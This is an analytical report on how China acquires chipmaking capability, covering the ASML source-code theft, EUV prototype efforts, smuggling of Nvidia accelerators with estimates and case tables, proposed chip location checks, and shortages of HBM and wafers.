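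EUV light is difficult to make. Inside the machine, a laser hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning them into plasma at about 200,000°C, which gives off the light. The tin must not build up on the mirror that collects the light. The German company Trumpf supplies the laser, and Cymer, an American company that ASML bought in 2013, develops the light source.

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a near-vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The German company Zeiss takes months to make the mirrors. If one were as large as Germany, its biggest bump would be less than a millimeter high, according to Silicon Canals' *ASML in Veldhoven ships each EUV lithography machine in roughly 250 crates*. Each mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, so about 2% is left after 11 reflections. If copied mirrors each reflected 65%, less than 1% would be left, and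 the machine would need more than twice as long for each exposure.

A stage moves the wafer under the light and must position it to within a fraction of a nanometer while the mask moves in step. The vacuum makes this harder because no air carries heat away, and any material that gives off gas can dirty the mirrors. The Dutch company VDL supplies wafer-handling modules.

An EUV machine costs around $250 million, and the newest type costs considerably more. Each machine has more than 100,000 components (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026, *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*), and the most advanced weigh 180 tons. ASML sold 44 in 2024, according to its annual report. ASML's contracts forbid its core suppliers to sell EUV parts to anyone else. A thief who copied all of ASML's files would probably still lack the methods for polishing and coating mirrors, which belong to Zeiss.

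### XTAL and ASML's source code

The best-documented theft from ASML involved optical proximity correction (OPC) software, which calculates the changes to a mask's shapes that offset optical distortion. ASML's American subsidiary Brion develops the software.

In 2014 a former ASML engineer, Zongchang Yu, founded XTAL in Silicon Valley and, a month later, Dongfang Jingyuan Electron in Beijing. XTAL hired engineers from Brion. One of them, Wanyu Li, copied all 2 million lines of the OPC source code and gave about 30 engineers at the two companies access to part of it, according to a Bloomberg investigation republished by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. In January 2016 XTAL won a $27 million contract from Samsung. XTAL had taken two years to develop a product that ASML said had taken it ten years and $100 million.

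XTAL's lawyer admitted that Li stole the code but said XTAL never used it. A California jury found against XTAL in November 2018, and the court later ordered it to pay $845 million. ASML (2019) attributes the award mainly to the research costs that XTAL saved. The sum is a poor guide to the code's value because the jury also found malice, which allowed punitive damages. XTAL was bankrupt and could not pay, but ASML expected to get most of XTAL's intellectual property. Li and another engineer pleaded guilty to taking computer data, and neither went to prison.

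ASML's lawyers told the jury that the theft was "a plot to get technology for the Chinese government". Five months after the verdict, ASML (2019) called this speculation and said it had found no evidence of direct Chinese government involvement. It also said the software brought in less than 1% of its revenue and it had lost no business. ASML had a commercial reason to avoid accusing China, one of its largest markets. Yu had left for Beijing before police came to arrest him. In 2019, Dongfang received a Chinese patent covering OPC software. Although the American court could stop XTAL, Dongfang kept the engineers and whatever they had learned.

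This is one of the few cases where stolen files quickly led to a product that a customer agreed to buy. OPC software runs on computers that anyone can buy, and Samsung already had the lithography machines the software was meant for.

### Files taken to China and Russia

In February 2023 ASML disclosed that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology. It said the loss was not material to its business but that the employee might have broken export rules, according to BBC's *US-China chip war*. The Dutch newspaper NRC later reported that the former employee had gone to work for Huawei. Nobody has publicly linked the data to a particular Chinese machine.

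A Dutch court sentenced another former employee, German Aksenov, to three years in prison in July 2025 for sharing files with a contact in Russia. He had worked for ASML and the Dutch chipmaker NXP. The court convicted him of computer intrusion and of giving Russia technical assistance in breach of EU sanctions (Vifflin, *Former ASML employee gets jail sentence for leaking tech files*, 2025). He shared files about chip manufacturing between January 2023 and August 2024, but the court acquitted him of carrying similar files to Russia himself (Duane Morris, *Netherlands*, 2025). Aksenov said he had kept the files for professional use (The Moscow Times, 2025). Prosecutors had asked for four years, but the court had no evidence that anyone paid him.

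Russia makes chips at about 90nm and older, and sanctions stop it from buying new Western machines. Files about modern chipmaking might help its engineers run old equipment better, but couldn't give them an advanced factory.

### The prototype in Shenzhen

China has far more money, engineers and machines to combine with such files. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a government project had completed an EUV prototype in a guarded Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. Huawei coordinates the companies and institutes involved. The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor because the team failed to make it as compact as ASML's and enlarged it to get more power. It produced EUV light but had not made a working chip by December 2025.

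Former ASML engineers built it by reverse engineering ASML's machines, and people who know the project told Reuters that this would have been nearly impossible without them. Several were recently retired and born in China. Some used false names to hide their identities even from colleagues in the building. Since 2019, China has offered chip specialists from abroad signing bonuses that start at 3–5 million yuan ($420,000–700,000), much as its chipmakers have paid to recruit people from TSMC. One recruit, Lin Nan, used to lead ASML's work on light sources. Lin's team at a Shanghai institute filed eight patents on light sources in 18 months.

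The team also used parts from older ASML machines, from ASML's suppliers through the second-hand market, and from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them, with a camera over each desk and a bonus for success. Used parts let the engineers test their own components in a complete machine before they can make every part themselves. But China would need a regular supply of new parts to equip factories, and the prototype's optics are still much worse than Zeiss's.

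### What happened in 2026

In June 2026 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML's leaders that one of its best machines might have reached China. The Next Web reported that Lutnick's team believed ASML had shipped EUV components and transport equipment there but would not show ASML its evidence. ASML denied the claims. Techzine's *U.S. concerned about possible ASML EUV leak to China* quotes a denial that also covers components made for EUV machines, and notes that the machines need constant maintenance by ASML's staff. A Dutch foreign ministry note, *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (2026), calls the claims rumors. ASML's denial covers what ASML shipped, not what others resold, so it is compatible with Reuters' account of the prototype.

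Chinese researchers have also announced new light sources. In October the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex presented a 15-watt source that it said had 90% Chinese parts. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts it three to five years from mass production. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached around 100 watts, compared with roughly 600 for ASML's production machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). With the same optics, a 15-watt source would have to expose each wafer for 40 times as long as a 600-watt one.

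Predictions of when China will have EUV differ by more than ten years, largely because they refer to different milestones.

| Source of the date | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government's goal, reported by Reuters | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project, quoted by Reuters | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| Low and colleagues | Large-scale commercial use | 2037–2039 |

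Low and colleagues think ASML needed 12 to 14 years from a comparable stage, and they add this to 2025, when China completed its prototype, to get an estimate of 2037 to 2039. The estimate depends on which ASML machine counts as comparable. ASML built its first working prototype in 2001, 18 years before the first commercial chips, and the same gap would put China's first commercial chips in 2043. However, China knows which approach worked, so its engineers can skip steps such as ASML's trial of xenon before it settled on tin. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable machine within ten years, and suspect that some announcements are meant to attract funding or to persuade the US to relax its controls.

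A few working chips by 2030 seem plausible, but they would add almost nothing to China's supply of accelerators. The late 2030s is a better estimate for volume production, but it is very uncertain because ASML is the only precedent and AI may speed up the engineering.

### Printing one layer in several passes

Until then, China's advanced chips depend on DUV machines. The best of these are immersion machines, which have a film of water between the lens and the wafer. They can print a half-pitch as small as 36 nanometers in a single exposure, but the densest wiring in TSMC's 7nm process has a half-pitch of 20 nanometers. Factories get around this limit with multiple patterning.

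In one version, engineers divide the pattern among several masks. They print and etch every second line, then coat the wafer again and print the lines in between. Each pass has to line up with the one before. If the second set of lines lands 2.5 nanometers to one side, gaps that should all be 20 nanometers wide alternate between 17.5 and 22.5, and some wires may touch or break.

Another version avoids most of this problem. The factory prints temporary lines, deposits a thin film on their sides, and removes the lines, leaving two walls of film for each line. Doing this twice, which is called self-aligned quadruple patterning, turns one line into four. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) reports that Huawei has filed patents for this method. The method produces only parallel lines, so the factory needs further masks to cut them into circuits.

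Both versions make production slower and riskier. Suppose a chip has ten layers that each need either one EUV exposure or four DUV exposures, and every extra exposure adds four steps. Using DUV then adds 120 steps. If each one ruins 0.1% of the dies, the factory loses 11% of its output, and at 0.3% it loses 30%. This is probably one reason for SMIC's low yields. The factory also needs more machines, because ASML's best immersion model can expose 330 wafers an hour, but only about 80 if each wafer needs four exposures.

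Zeiss chief executive Frank Rohmund thinks China can make some advanced chips this way but will struggle to compete commercially, according to Digital Citizen's *Zeiss CEO Says China Needs EUV Tools to Compete*. TrendForce (2025) reported that a Chinese immersion machine now on trial could in theory reach 5nm, but at lower yields.

CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* explains that SMIC made its 7nm chips with DUV machines bought from ASML. Chinese replacements are only beginning to appear. Tom's Hardware reports that China plans to make about five immersion machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML makes around 130 a year. Techzine's *Huawei leads China's development of an ASML alternative* gives a target of 12 for 2026. China imported about 180 DUV machines from 2021 to 2024, and building that many at 20 a year would take about nine years.

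These machines also rely on foreign parts. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that many important components come from Japan and that the leading model uses Zeiss projection lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. The lenses may have come from used ASML machines.

A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would stop ASML from selling immersion machines to SMIC, Huawei and several other Chinese companies, and from servicing the ones they already have. Quell (2026) reports in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said on November 26 that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". A service ban would threaten existing production because the machines need regular adjustment and replacement parts.

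### What can be stolen, bought or recruited

The times below are rough judgments based on these cases.

| What China needs | How it could get it | Time until it helps to make chips |
|---|---|---|
| OPC software | Stolen files and engineers who understand them | About two years, as at XTAL |
| Service manuals for DUV machines | Stolen files | Months, if the machines and spare parts are there |
| More immersion DUV machines | Purchase while export rules allow it | One to two years |
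| Drawings and control software for EUV machines | Stolen files | No use alone; may save years for a team that is already building one |
| Experience with EUV | Recruitment | Six years from the 2019 hiring drive to a prototype that makes no chips |
| EUV mirrors | Used parts for a prototype; its own industry for production | Probably ten years or more |

The service manuals are probably the most valuable files in the table for China's chip output in the next few years, even though they describe old technology. SMIC already has the machines, and the manuals could help it keep the machines running if ASML's technicians had to leave.

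EUV drawings are worth more to China now than they were in 2019, because China has a prototype to improve and people who can read the drawings. If stolen files halved the 12 to 14 years that Low and colleagues expect China to need, commercial production would begin in 2031 or 2032, an enormous gain for China. But a drawing can specify a mirror's shape to a fraction of a nanometer without explaining how to polish it, and one missing part would hold up the whole machine. Low and colleagues also point out that ASML improved its machines by working with TSMC, Samsung and Intel on real wafers. China's toolmakers need the same help from SMIC, which has to give up production time to provide it.

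## Smuggled Nvidia chips as an alternative to stealing designs

A finished Nvidia accelerator contains the design, TSMC's silicon, HBM and advanced packaging, all of which China has struggled to obtain separately. A buyer who couldn't build a chip or a factory can still install and use it.

Most smuggled chips are bought rather than stolen. A front company pays the normal price for them, usually inside servers, and ships them to China without the required US license. Nvidia and the server maker still get paid, as TSMC presumably did for the dies that reached Huawei.

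### The main cases

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. They allege that he and others sold $2.5 billion of servers to a company that passed most of them on to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China, all shipped in April and May 2025. The buyer was reportedly OBON, a Bangkok firm. Grunewald (2026) calculates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-center capacity, while all of Thailand has a few hundred. OBON is therefore unlikely to have used them all itself.

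On October 1, 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business. Prosecutors allege that servers worth more than $300 million went to China through Malaysia and Singapore, with false paperwork about who would use them (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, *5G CATS*, 2026). Some of the servers held gaming cards, which have no HBM, so Chinese demand extends well beyond Nvidia's best accelerators.

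The evidence against Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is weaker. Megaspeed bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, and rented computing power to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of the chips. US officials suspect that some of the other 50,000 went to China. Megaspeed denies smuggling any, and Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses. The Justice Department has taken over the investigation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats want records of how officials handled it.

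On November 8, 2026, Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation after reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Nvidia said the board had "no reason to believe that either national security or NVIDIA secrets were compromised". The board reinstated Huang on November 23, and the investigation continued.

The table uses Epoch AI's chip counts for the smaller cases.

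| Case | Size | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion in servers | Charges; no verdict reported |
| Earthmade Computer | Over $300 million in servers | Charges; no verdict reported |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 chips missing in the first audit | Under investigation; denies smuggling |
| Aperia, a Singapore cloud company | About 10,000 chips, worth $250 million | Chief executive pleaded not guilty |
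| ALX Solutions, California | About 1,600 chips | Charges against two people, August 2025 |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100s | Charges against four men, November 2025 |
| Hao Global, Texas | 1,776 H100s | Guilty plea |

Of the cases in the table, only the Hao Global case is based on an admission of guilt. When Hao Global made its first purchase in October 2024, it told Lenovo's compliance staff that the chips were for an American user, The Wire China reports. The real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. The chips traveled from North Carolina through New York and Singapore to Hong Kong.

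Penalties have been small compared with these sums. Fortune (2026) counted nearly $420 million in US penalties and forfeitures over 12 months for smuggling semiconductor technology to China. But $252 million of that came from Applied Materials, which shipped factory machines rather than AI chips.

Even Nvidia's largest systems have turned up in China. In November 2026 a GB300 NVL72, a rack that links 72 GPUs, appeared at a site in Shanghai. Its maker, Gigabyte, said it had sent the rack to Malaysia in late 2025 as a licensed sample, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). Nobody has confirmed how the rack got to Shanghai.

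### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. It combined two methods. In the first, it added up known cases, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and discounted them because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. It then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. In the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each probably sells in a year.

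The detection rate is the weakest part of the first method. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of the smuggling, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but its range runs from 10% to 80%. If the known cases came to 200,000 H100-equivalents after the discount, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 2 million at 10%.

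| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis | Published November 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts | – |

The first three estimates agree partly because they share assumptions. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's method for counting sales inside China.

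The estimate of 1.5 gigawatts comes from SemiAnalysis' model, which tracks where AI chips are made and where they go. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, say it excludes the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for legal sale in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converted the estimate into up to 1.5 million GPUs, which implies 1 kilowatt per GPU. A complete server uses more, roughly 1.3 kilowatts per H100 and 1.8 per GPU in Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. If the 1.5 gigawatts covers whole servers, it would supply about 1.15 million H100s or 830,000 Blackwell GPUs.

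Trade statistics also point to large-scale smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion in server exports to China. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) considers smuggling a plausible explanation for the gap. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) finds at least $11 billion in suspicious server trade in 2026. The category includes ordinary servers, but the average price was $350,000–450,000, which is typical of AI servers.

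At $400,000 per eight-GPU server, $11 billion would buy about 220,000 GPUs. Adding these to Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips through 2025 gives nearly 700,000, not far below 830,000. A total of 1.5 million looks high, though it is possible because the trade data miss some routes.

Nvidia long maintained that there was no evidence that its chips were being diverted. According to PC Gamer, the Financial Times estimated that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months of 2025, but found no sign that Nvidia was involved or knew about it.

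### What buyers pay

Hao Global paid Lenovo $10.8 million for 60 boards with room for eight H100s each, or $22,500 per chip if the boards were full. Liu reports in *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* that an electrical appliance company in eastern China agreed to pay $120 million for 300 servers with eight H100s each, or $50,000 per chip. The comparison exaggerates the markup because a server also includes processors, memory and networking.

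Deals for which both prices are known give a better comparison.

| Deal | Normal price per chip | Price in China per chip | Markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,000 chips | $25,000 | $51,500 | 106% |
| 4,800 chips | $37,500 | $47,900 | 28% |

Both deals are from a list by Epoch AI, which thinks markups of 50–100% are possible in general. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that a server with eight Blackwell B200 chips cost 3–3.5 million yuan ($420,000–490,000) in China, about 50% more than in the US.

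The appliance company's order was worth more than the $100 million asking price for AMD's stolen design files, which have no known buyer. Chips appeal to far more buyers because a customer can test one before paying and doesn't need chip engineers to use it. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, according to C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade. Chinese law doesn't forbid selling these chips, so dealers can advertise openly.

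AI developers may be using smuggled Nvidia chips too, but the evidence is disputed. According to Tom's Hardware, six unnamed people told The Information that DeepSeek had used several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips, a claim Nvidia called far-fetched. Chinese financing documents indicate that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor. Moonshot disputes the documents.

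### What 100,000 smuggled chips would replace

To match 100,000 smuggled Nvidia chips, China would have to make many more of its own. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 80% of the computing power of an H100, and Epoch AI's figures imply that a B200 has about 2.5 times as much as an H100. The table assumes that each 910C needs two dies and eight HBM stacks, that 75% of the chips survive packaging, and that SMIC gets 32 good dies from a wafer, in line with its reported yield of nearly 40%.

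| Needed to match | 100,000 H100s | 100,000 B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Working Ascend 910Cs | 125,000 | 312,500 |
| Good logic dies | 333,000 | 833,000 |
| SMIC wafers | 10,400 | 26,000 |
| HBM stacks | 1.3 million | 3.3 million |

SMIC could make 26,000 7nm wafers in less than six weeks at its late-2024 rate of 20,000 a month. The memory would be much harder to find, since CXMT would need 20 months to make 3.3 million HBM stacks at its forecast 2026 output of about 2 million. A smuggled B200 may therefore help China more by supplying HBM than by saving SMIC's wafers.

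These figures compare peak arithmetic and probably understate the value of the Nvidia chips. DeepSeek reportedly found that a 910C delivers 60% of an H100's performance when running models. At that rate, replacing 100,000 H100s would take about 167,000 910Cs. Most AI software also already runs on Nvidia's chips.

### What smuggled chips lack

Nvidia says it provides no support or repairs for restricted products, so buyers depend on repair shops like the ones in China shown in GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), which salvage parts from dead boards. Repairs matter because large clusters break often. In Meta's Llama 3 training run, faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions, an annual rate of about 6% of the GPUs. At that rate, an owner of 100,000 chips would have about 6,000 such faults a year, though restarting the chip would fix some of them.

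The supply is also unreliable. A developer planning a large training run needs thousands of matching chips in one place, with fast connections between them. Smugglers may deliver a few hundred at a time, or nothing for months after an arrest. In 2025 Chinese companies planned data centers with 115,000 banned Nvidia GPUs. TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China* reports that people familiar with US investigations told Bloomberg they knew of no smuggling network able to bring so many to one location. The alleged Supermicro shipments, which Epoch AI puts at about 80,000 chips, suggest this doubt may be out of date.

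A smuggled chip also does little to help its owner make the next one, because taking it apart doesn't reveal TSMC's process recipe. When Nvidia releases a better generation, the owner has to smuggle again. The newest racks are harder to hide than single servers because they weigh more than a ton and need liquid cooling.

### Lawful sales and rented computing

Demand for smuggled chips surged in April 2025, when the US banned sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China under earlier rules. After the US lifted the ban in July, gray-market demand seemed to fall, according to Epoch AI. This suggests that some buyers had turned to smugglers only because they couldn't buy the H20 legally.

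The H20 cost more than a smuggled H100 for the same processing power. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with the combined processing power of about 220,000 H100s, which works out to roughly $82,000 per H100-equivalent. A smuggled H100 cost about $50,000. The H20 was better value for generating text, where memory speed matters more, but a company that wanted to train models had good reason to prefer smuggled chips.

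The H200, which the US has allowed case by case since January 2026, is a much closer substitute. By then, Chinese customers had reportedly ordered more than 2 million and Nvidia had 700,000 in stock, according to IFP, an American think tank. But Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November. Buyers who can't get a lawful H200, or who want a Blackwell chip, still have a reason to smuggle. More exports would also have a downside for the US, since each H200 sold uses resources that, by IFP's calculation, could have produced B200s with 1.7 times its processing performance.

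Renting computing power in another country avoids most of the problems with smuggled chips. The data center's owner can get support and spare parts, and the customer doesn't have to move any hardware. Until November 2026, this was generally legal if neither the owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China. Patel, Doug and their colleagues argue that it also suited the US, which could monitor Chinese developers and cut off their access almost instantly. Supporters of tighter rules object that the developers got the same computing power that smuggled chips would have given them.

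The license requirement for overseas data centers that took effect on November 19 makes renting harder, so it could push some customers toward smugglers. But the same rule restricts chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which feature in most of the smuggling cases. Nanos and his colleagues cite a report that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to Southeast Asia. They also say data-center operators there who had signed Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Smuggling may become harder in the long run, but these second-hand chips could supply smugglers for a while. Nanos and his colleagues say Chinese companies can still build data centers in the US and use them from abroad.

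### Checking where a chip is

Investigators have usually reconstructed smuggling routes from shipping and payment records, months or years after the chips left. Several proposals would instead use the chip itself to verify its location. The simplest is software that reports the chip's status, such as Nvidia's optional fleet-management service, but the chip's operator can remove the software.

A more reliable method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A signal in optical fiber needs about 10 microseconds to travel one kilometer and back, so a reply that arrives within 5 milliseconds must have come from less than 500 kilometers away. The chip identifies itself by signing the reply with a secret key stored inside it. Delays in computers and networks make the result less precise, with each extra millisecond adding about 100 kilometers to the possible distance.

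Rajaraman and colleagues propose putting a 5G radio inside the accelerator's package, so that the reply doesn't pass through the owner's computer. In their simulations, ordinary 5G left about 39 milliseconds of uncertainty in the timing, or 3,900 kilometers in the location. A faster type of 5G connection reduced this to 2.6 milliseconds, or 260 kilometers, precise enough to tell most of Malaysia from China.

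Under this proposal, the chip would work only while it held a short-lived permit, which it would renew by passing another check. About one legitimate reply in a thousand would arrive too late, so a missed check would pause the chip rather than disable it permanently. The system would report a chip as suspicious only if it had failed nine or more of its last 1,000 checks.

Rajaraman and colleagues have tested the timing only in simulation, with one device on an otherwise idle network. A data center would have thousands of chips and would need its own 5G cell, run by an independent operator. The radio also has to be built into new chips, so it couldn't locate the hundreds of thousands already in China. Software timing checks could work on some existing chips sooner, but they would be less precise.

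Location checks could also make lawful sales harder. Chinese regulators have questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips, and a lock that an American agency could control would give Chinese buyers another reason to choose Huawei.

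## Which chokepoints decide what a theft is worth

A stolen design, recipe or chip helps China most when it supplies something China lacks. In late 2026 China's tightest shortage is in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so it could build relatively few accelerators even with an excellent stolen design. As the shortage eases, designs will become more valuable to steal.

### Five scarce steps

A few companies control the main steps in making an AI chip. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic and has no rival of similar scale in advanced packaging, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce limits on AI development. The study concludes that nobody could build a secret factory for leading AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex.

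The replacement times and the last column in this table are judgments based on the evidence so far.

| Step | Suppliers | Best Chinese substitute in late 2026 | Time to replace it | Would stolen files help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers | TSMC, almost all; Samsung and Intel | SMIC, perhaps 20,000–40,000 7nm-class wafers a month | After 2030 for anything denser than 5nm-class | Yes, mainly by raising yield |
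| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | One prototype; no production | Late 2030s | They could save years for the team already building one |
| HBM | SK Hynix 57%, Samsung 22%, Micron 21% | CXMT and XMC, enough for about 240,000 accelerators in 2026 at best | 3–4 years to match current products; longer to match their volume | Yes, because China has factories ready to use them |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, most of it | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian and others; about 750,000 accelerators with HBM in 2026 | 1–3 years for current Ascend chips | Somewhat |
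| EDA software | Synopsys 31%, Cadence 30%, Siemens 13% | Empyrean; strongest in tools for analog circuits | 5 years or more for a full set at 7nm and below | Copies would work at first but soon go out of date |

The HBM shares are Counterpoint's estimates of revenue in the third quarter of 2025, and the EDA shares are TrendForce's for 2024.

Packaging is probably the chokepoint China can replace soonest. Chinese packaging companies have worked for foreign chipmakers for decades, and Epoch AI finds that US controls don't cover most of the tools for bonding dies together. Besi, a leading maker of these tools, made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from roughly 27% in the first six months of that year. TSMC is still well ahead. Its largest packages in 2026 cover 5.5 times the area that a lithography machine can expose at once, and it plans to reach 14 times by 2028.

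### Does China have enough 7nm wafers?

Estimates of China's advanced capacity differ by a factor of two or more. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a February Nikkei report that put 7nm and 5nm output below 20,000 wafers a month, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. In 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

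The two estimates may count different processes. Shilov's *China to increase leading edge chip output by 5x in two years* cites a UBS estimate of 30,000–50,000 wafers a month for all processes at 28nm and below. If that is right, SMIC's 7nm lines must have made considerably fewer, and Nikkei's figure is closer to actual output in early 2026. A second Chinese foundry, Hua Hong, may add several thousand 7nm wafers a month by the end of the year, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. TSMC makes about 1.3 million wafers a month, including those made on older processes.

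Huawei's accelerators need less of this capacity than one might expect. Epoch AI's estimates imply about 1.07 million Ascend 950s and 430,000 910Cs in 2026. If each wafer yields enough dies for 25 Ascend 950s, or 32 910C dies, and 80% of accelerators survive packaging, Huawei would need about 7,300 wafers a month. It would need fewer if it still has dies from TSMC.

Phones could easily use more. A wafer might hold about 320 working phone chips of the size Huawei used recently, so making 40 million a year would take another 10,400 wafers a month. That would bring Huawei's total close to 18,000, or nearly all of China's 7nm output if Nikkei's sources are right.

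That leaves little for Huawei's competitors. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call the wafer shortage a constraint "more immediate than design capability". Cambricon, one of the larger Chinese designers, hopes to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026. To do so, it needs a larger share of SMIC's production and enough HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. SMIC as a whole was running at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter and raising its prices, according to James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*.

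SMIC is also slower than TSMC. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with about three at TSMC for similar processes. If engineers had to wait for finished chips before trying each new fix, they could make about three attempts in two years at SMIC and eight at TSMC. TSMC's records of failed fixes could therefore save SMIC more time than they would save a faster foundry.

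### Why memory is scarcer still

Epoch AI expects only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators in 2026 to use Chinese HBM.

| Source of memory | Accelerators in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Other types of memory, with no HBM | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM from the stockpile and from smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Even 240,000 may be too high, because the estimate relies on a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT would raise the DRAM wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. CXMT had sent Huawei samples of HBM3 by October 2025, according to DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap*. But in January, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported that technical problems and pressure to use Chinese suppliers were delaying mass production. In late November,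 *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

The TrendForce bulletin also mentions Fujian Jinhua, which halted production after losing access to American machines. The company now makes small quantities of HBM2e, an older type of high-bandwidth memory, mostly for testing and niche uses.

HBM prices also point to this shortage. In *HBM smuggling*, Stan (2026) quotes a Shenzhen broker who said the price of a unit of HBM3E had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. If a unit is one stack, the four stacks in a smaller version of the Ascend 950DT would cost about $16,000, while Epoch AI assumes the whole accelerator sells for around $20,000. The HBM3E price comes from one anonymous dealer, but it is consistent with reports that Huawei has asked some customers to find their own memory. Huawei has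 also reportedly told some customers that its next flagship will rely largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, although US rules bar both companies from selling it HBM.

Memory is therefore the tightest limit on China's best accelerators, and wafers are a close second. Wafers may already be the tighter limit for chips that use other types of memory, and for smaller designers with little claim on SMIC's production.

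This makes know-how about HBM especially valuable. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* warns that stacking and assembly could hold back supply even if the DRAM dies are good. A thief might therefore gain more from a bonding recipe than from another DRAM recipe. In May 2025, South Korean prosecutors charged a former employee of SK Hynix's Chinese subsidiary with photographing thousands of pages of confidential material and using some of it to apply for a job at Huawei's chip-design company. The material reportedly covered image sensors and hybrid bonding, a way to join dies that future HBM may use.

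Better packaging would also let China make more accelerators from the memory it already has. If the share of accelerators that survive packaging rose from 80% to 90%, the same memory would supply about 844,000 accelerators instead of 750,000.

### The 2025 restrictions on design software

EDA software is the only one of the five chokepoints that a thief could copy in full. But a stolen copy would come without the updates that foundries and software companies keep making for new processes, and without the software company's engineers, whom designers depend on when something goes wrong.

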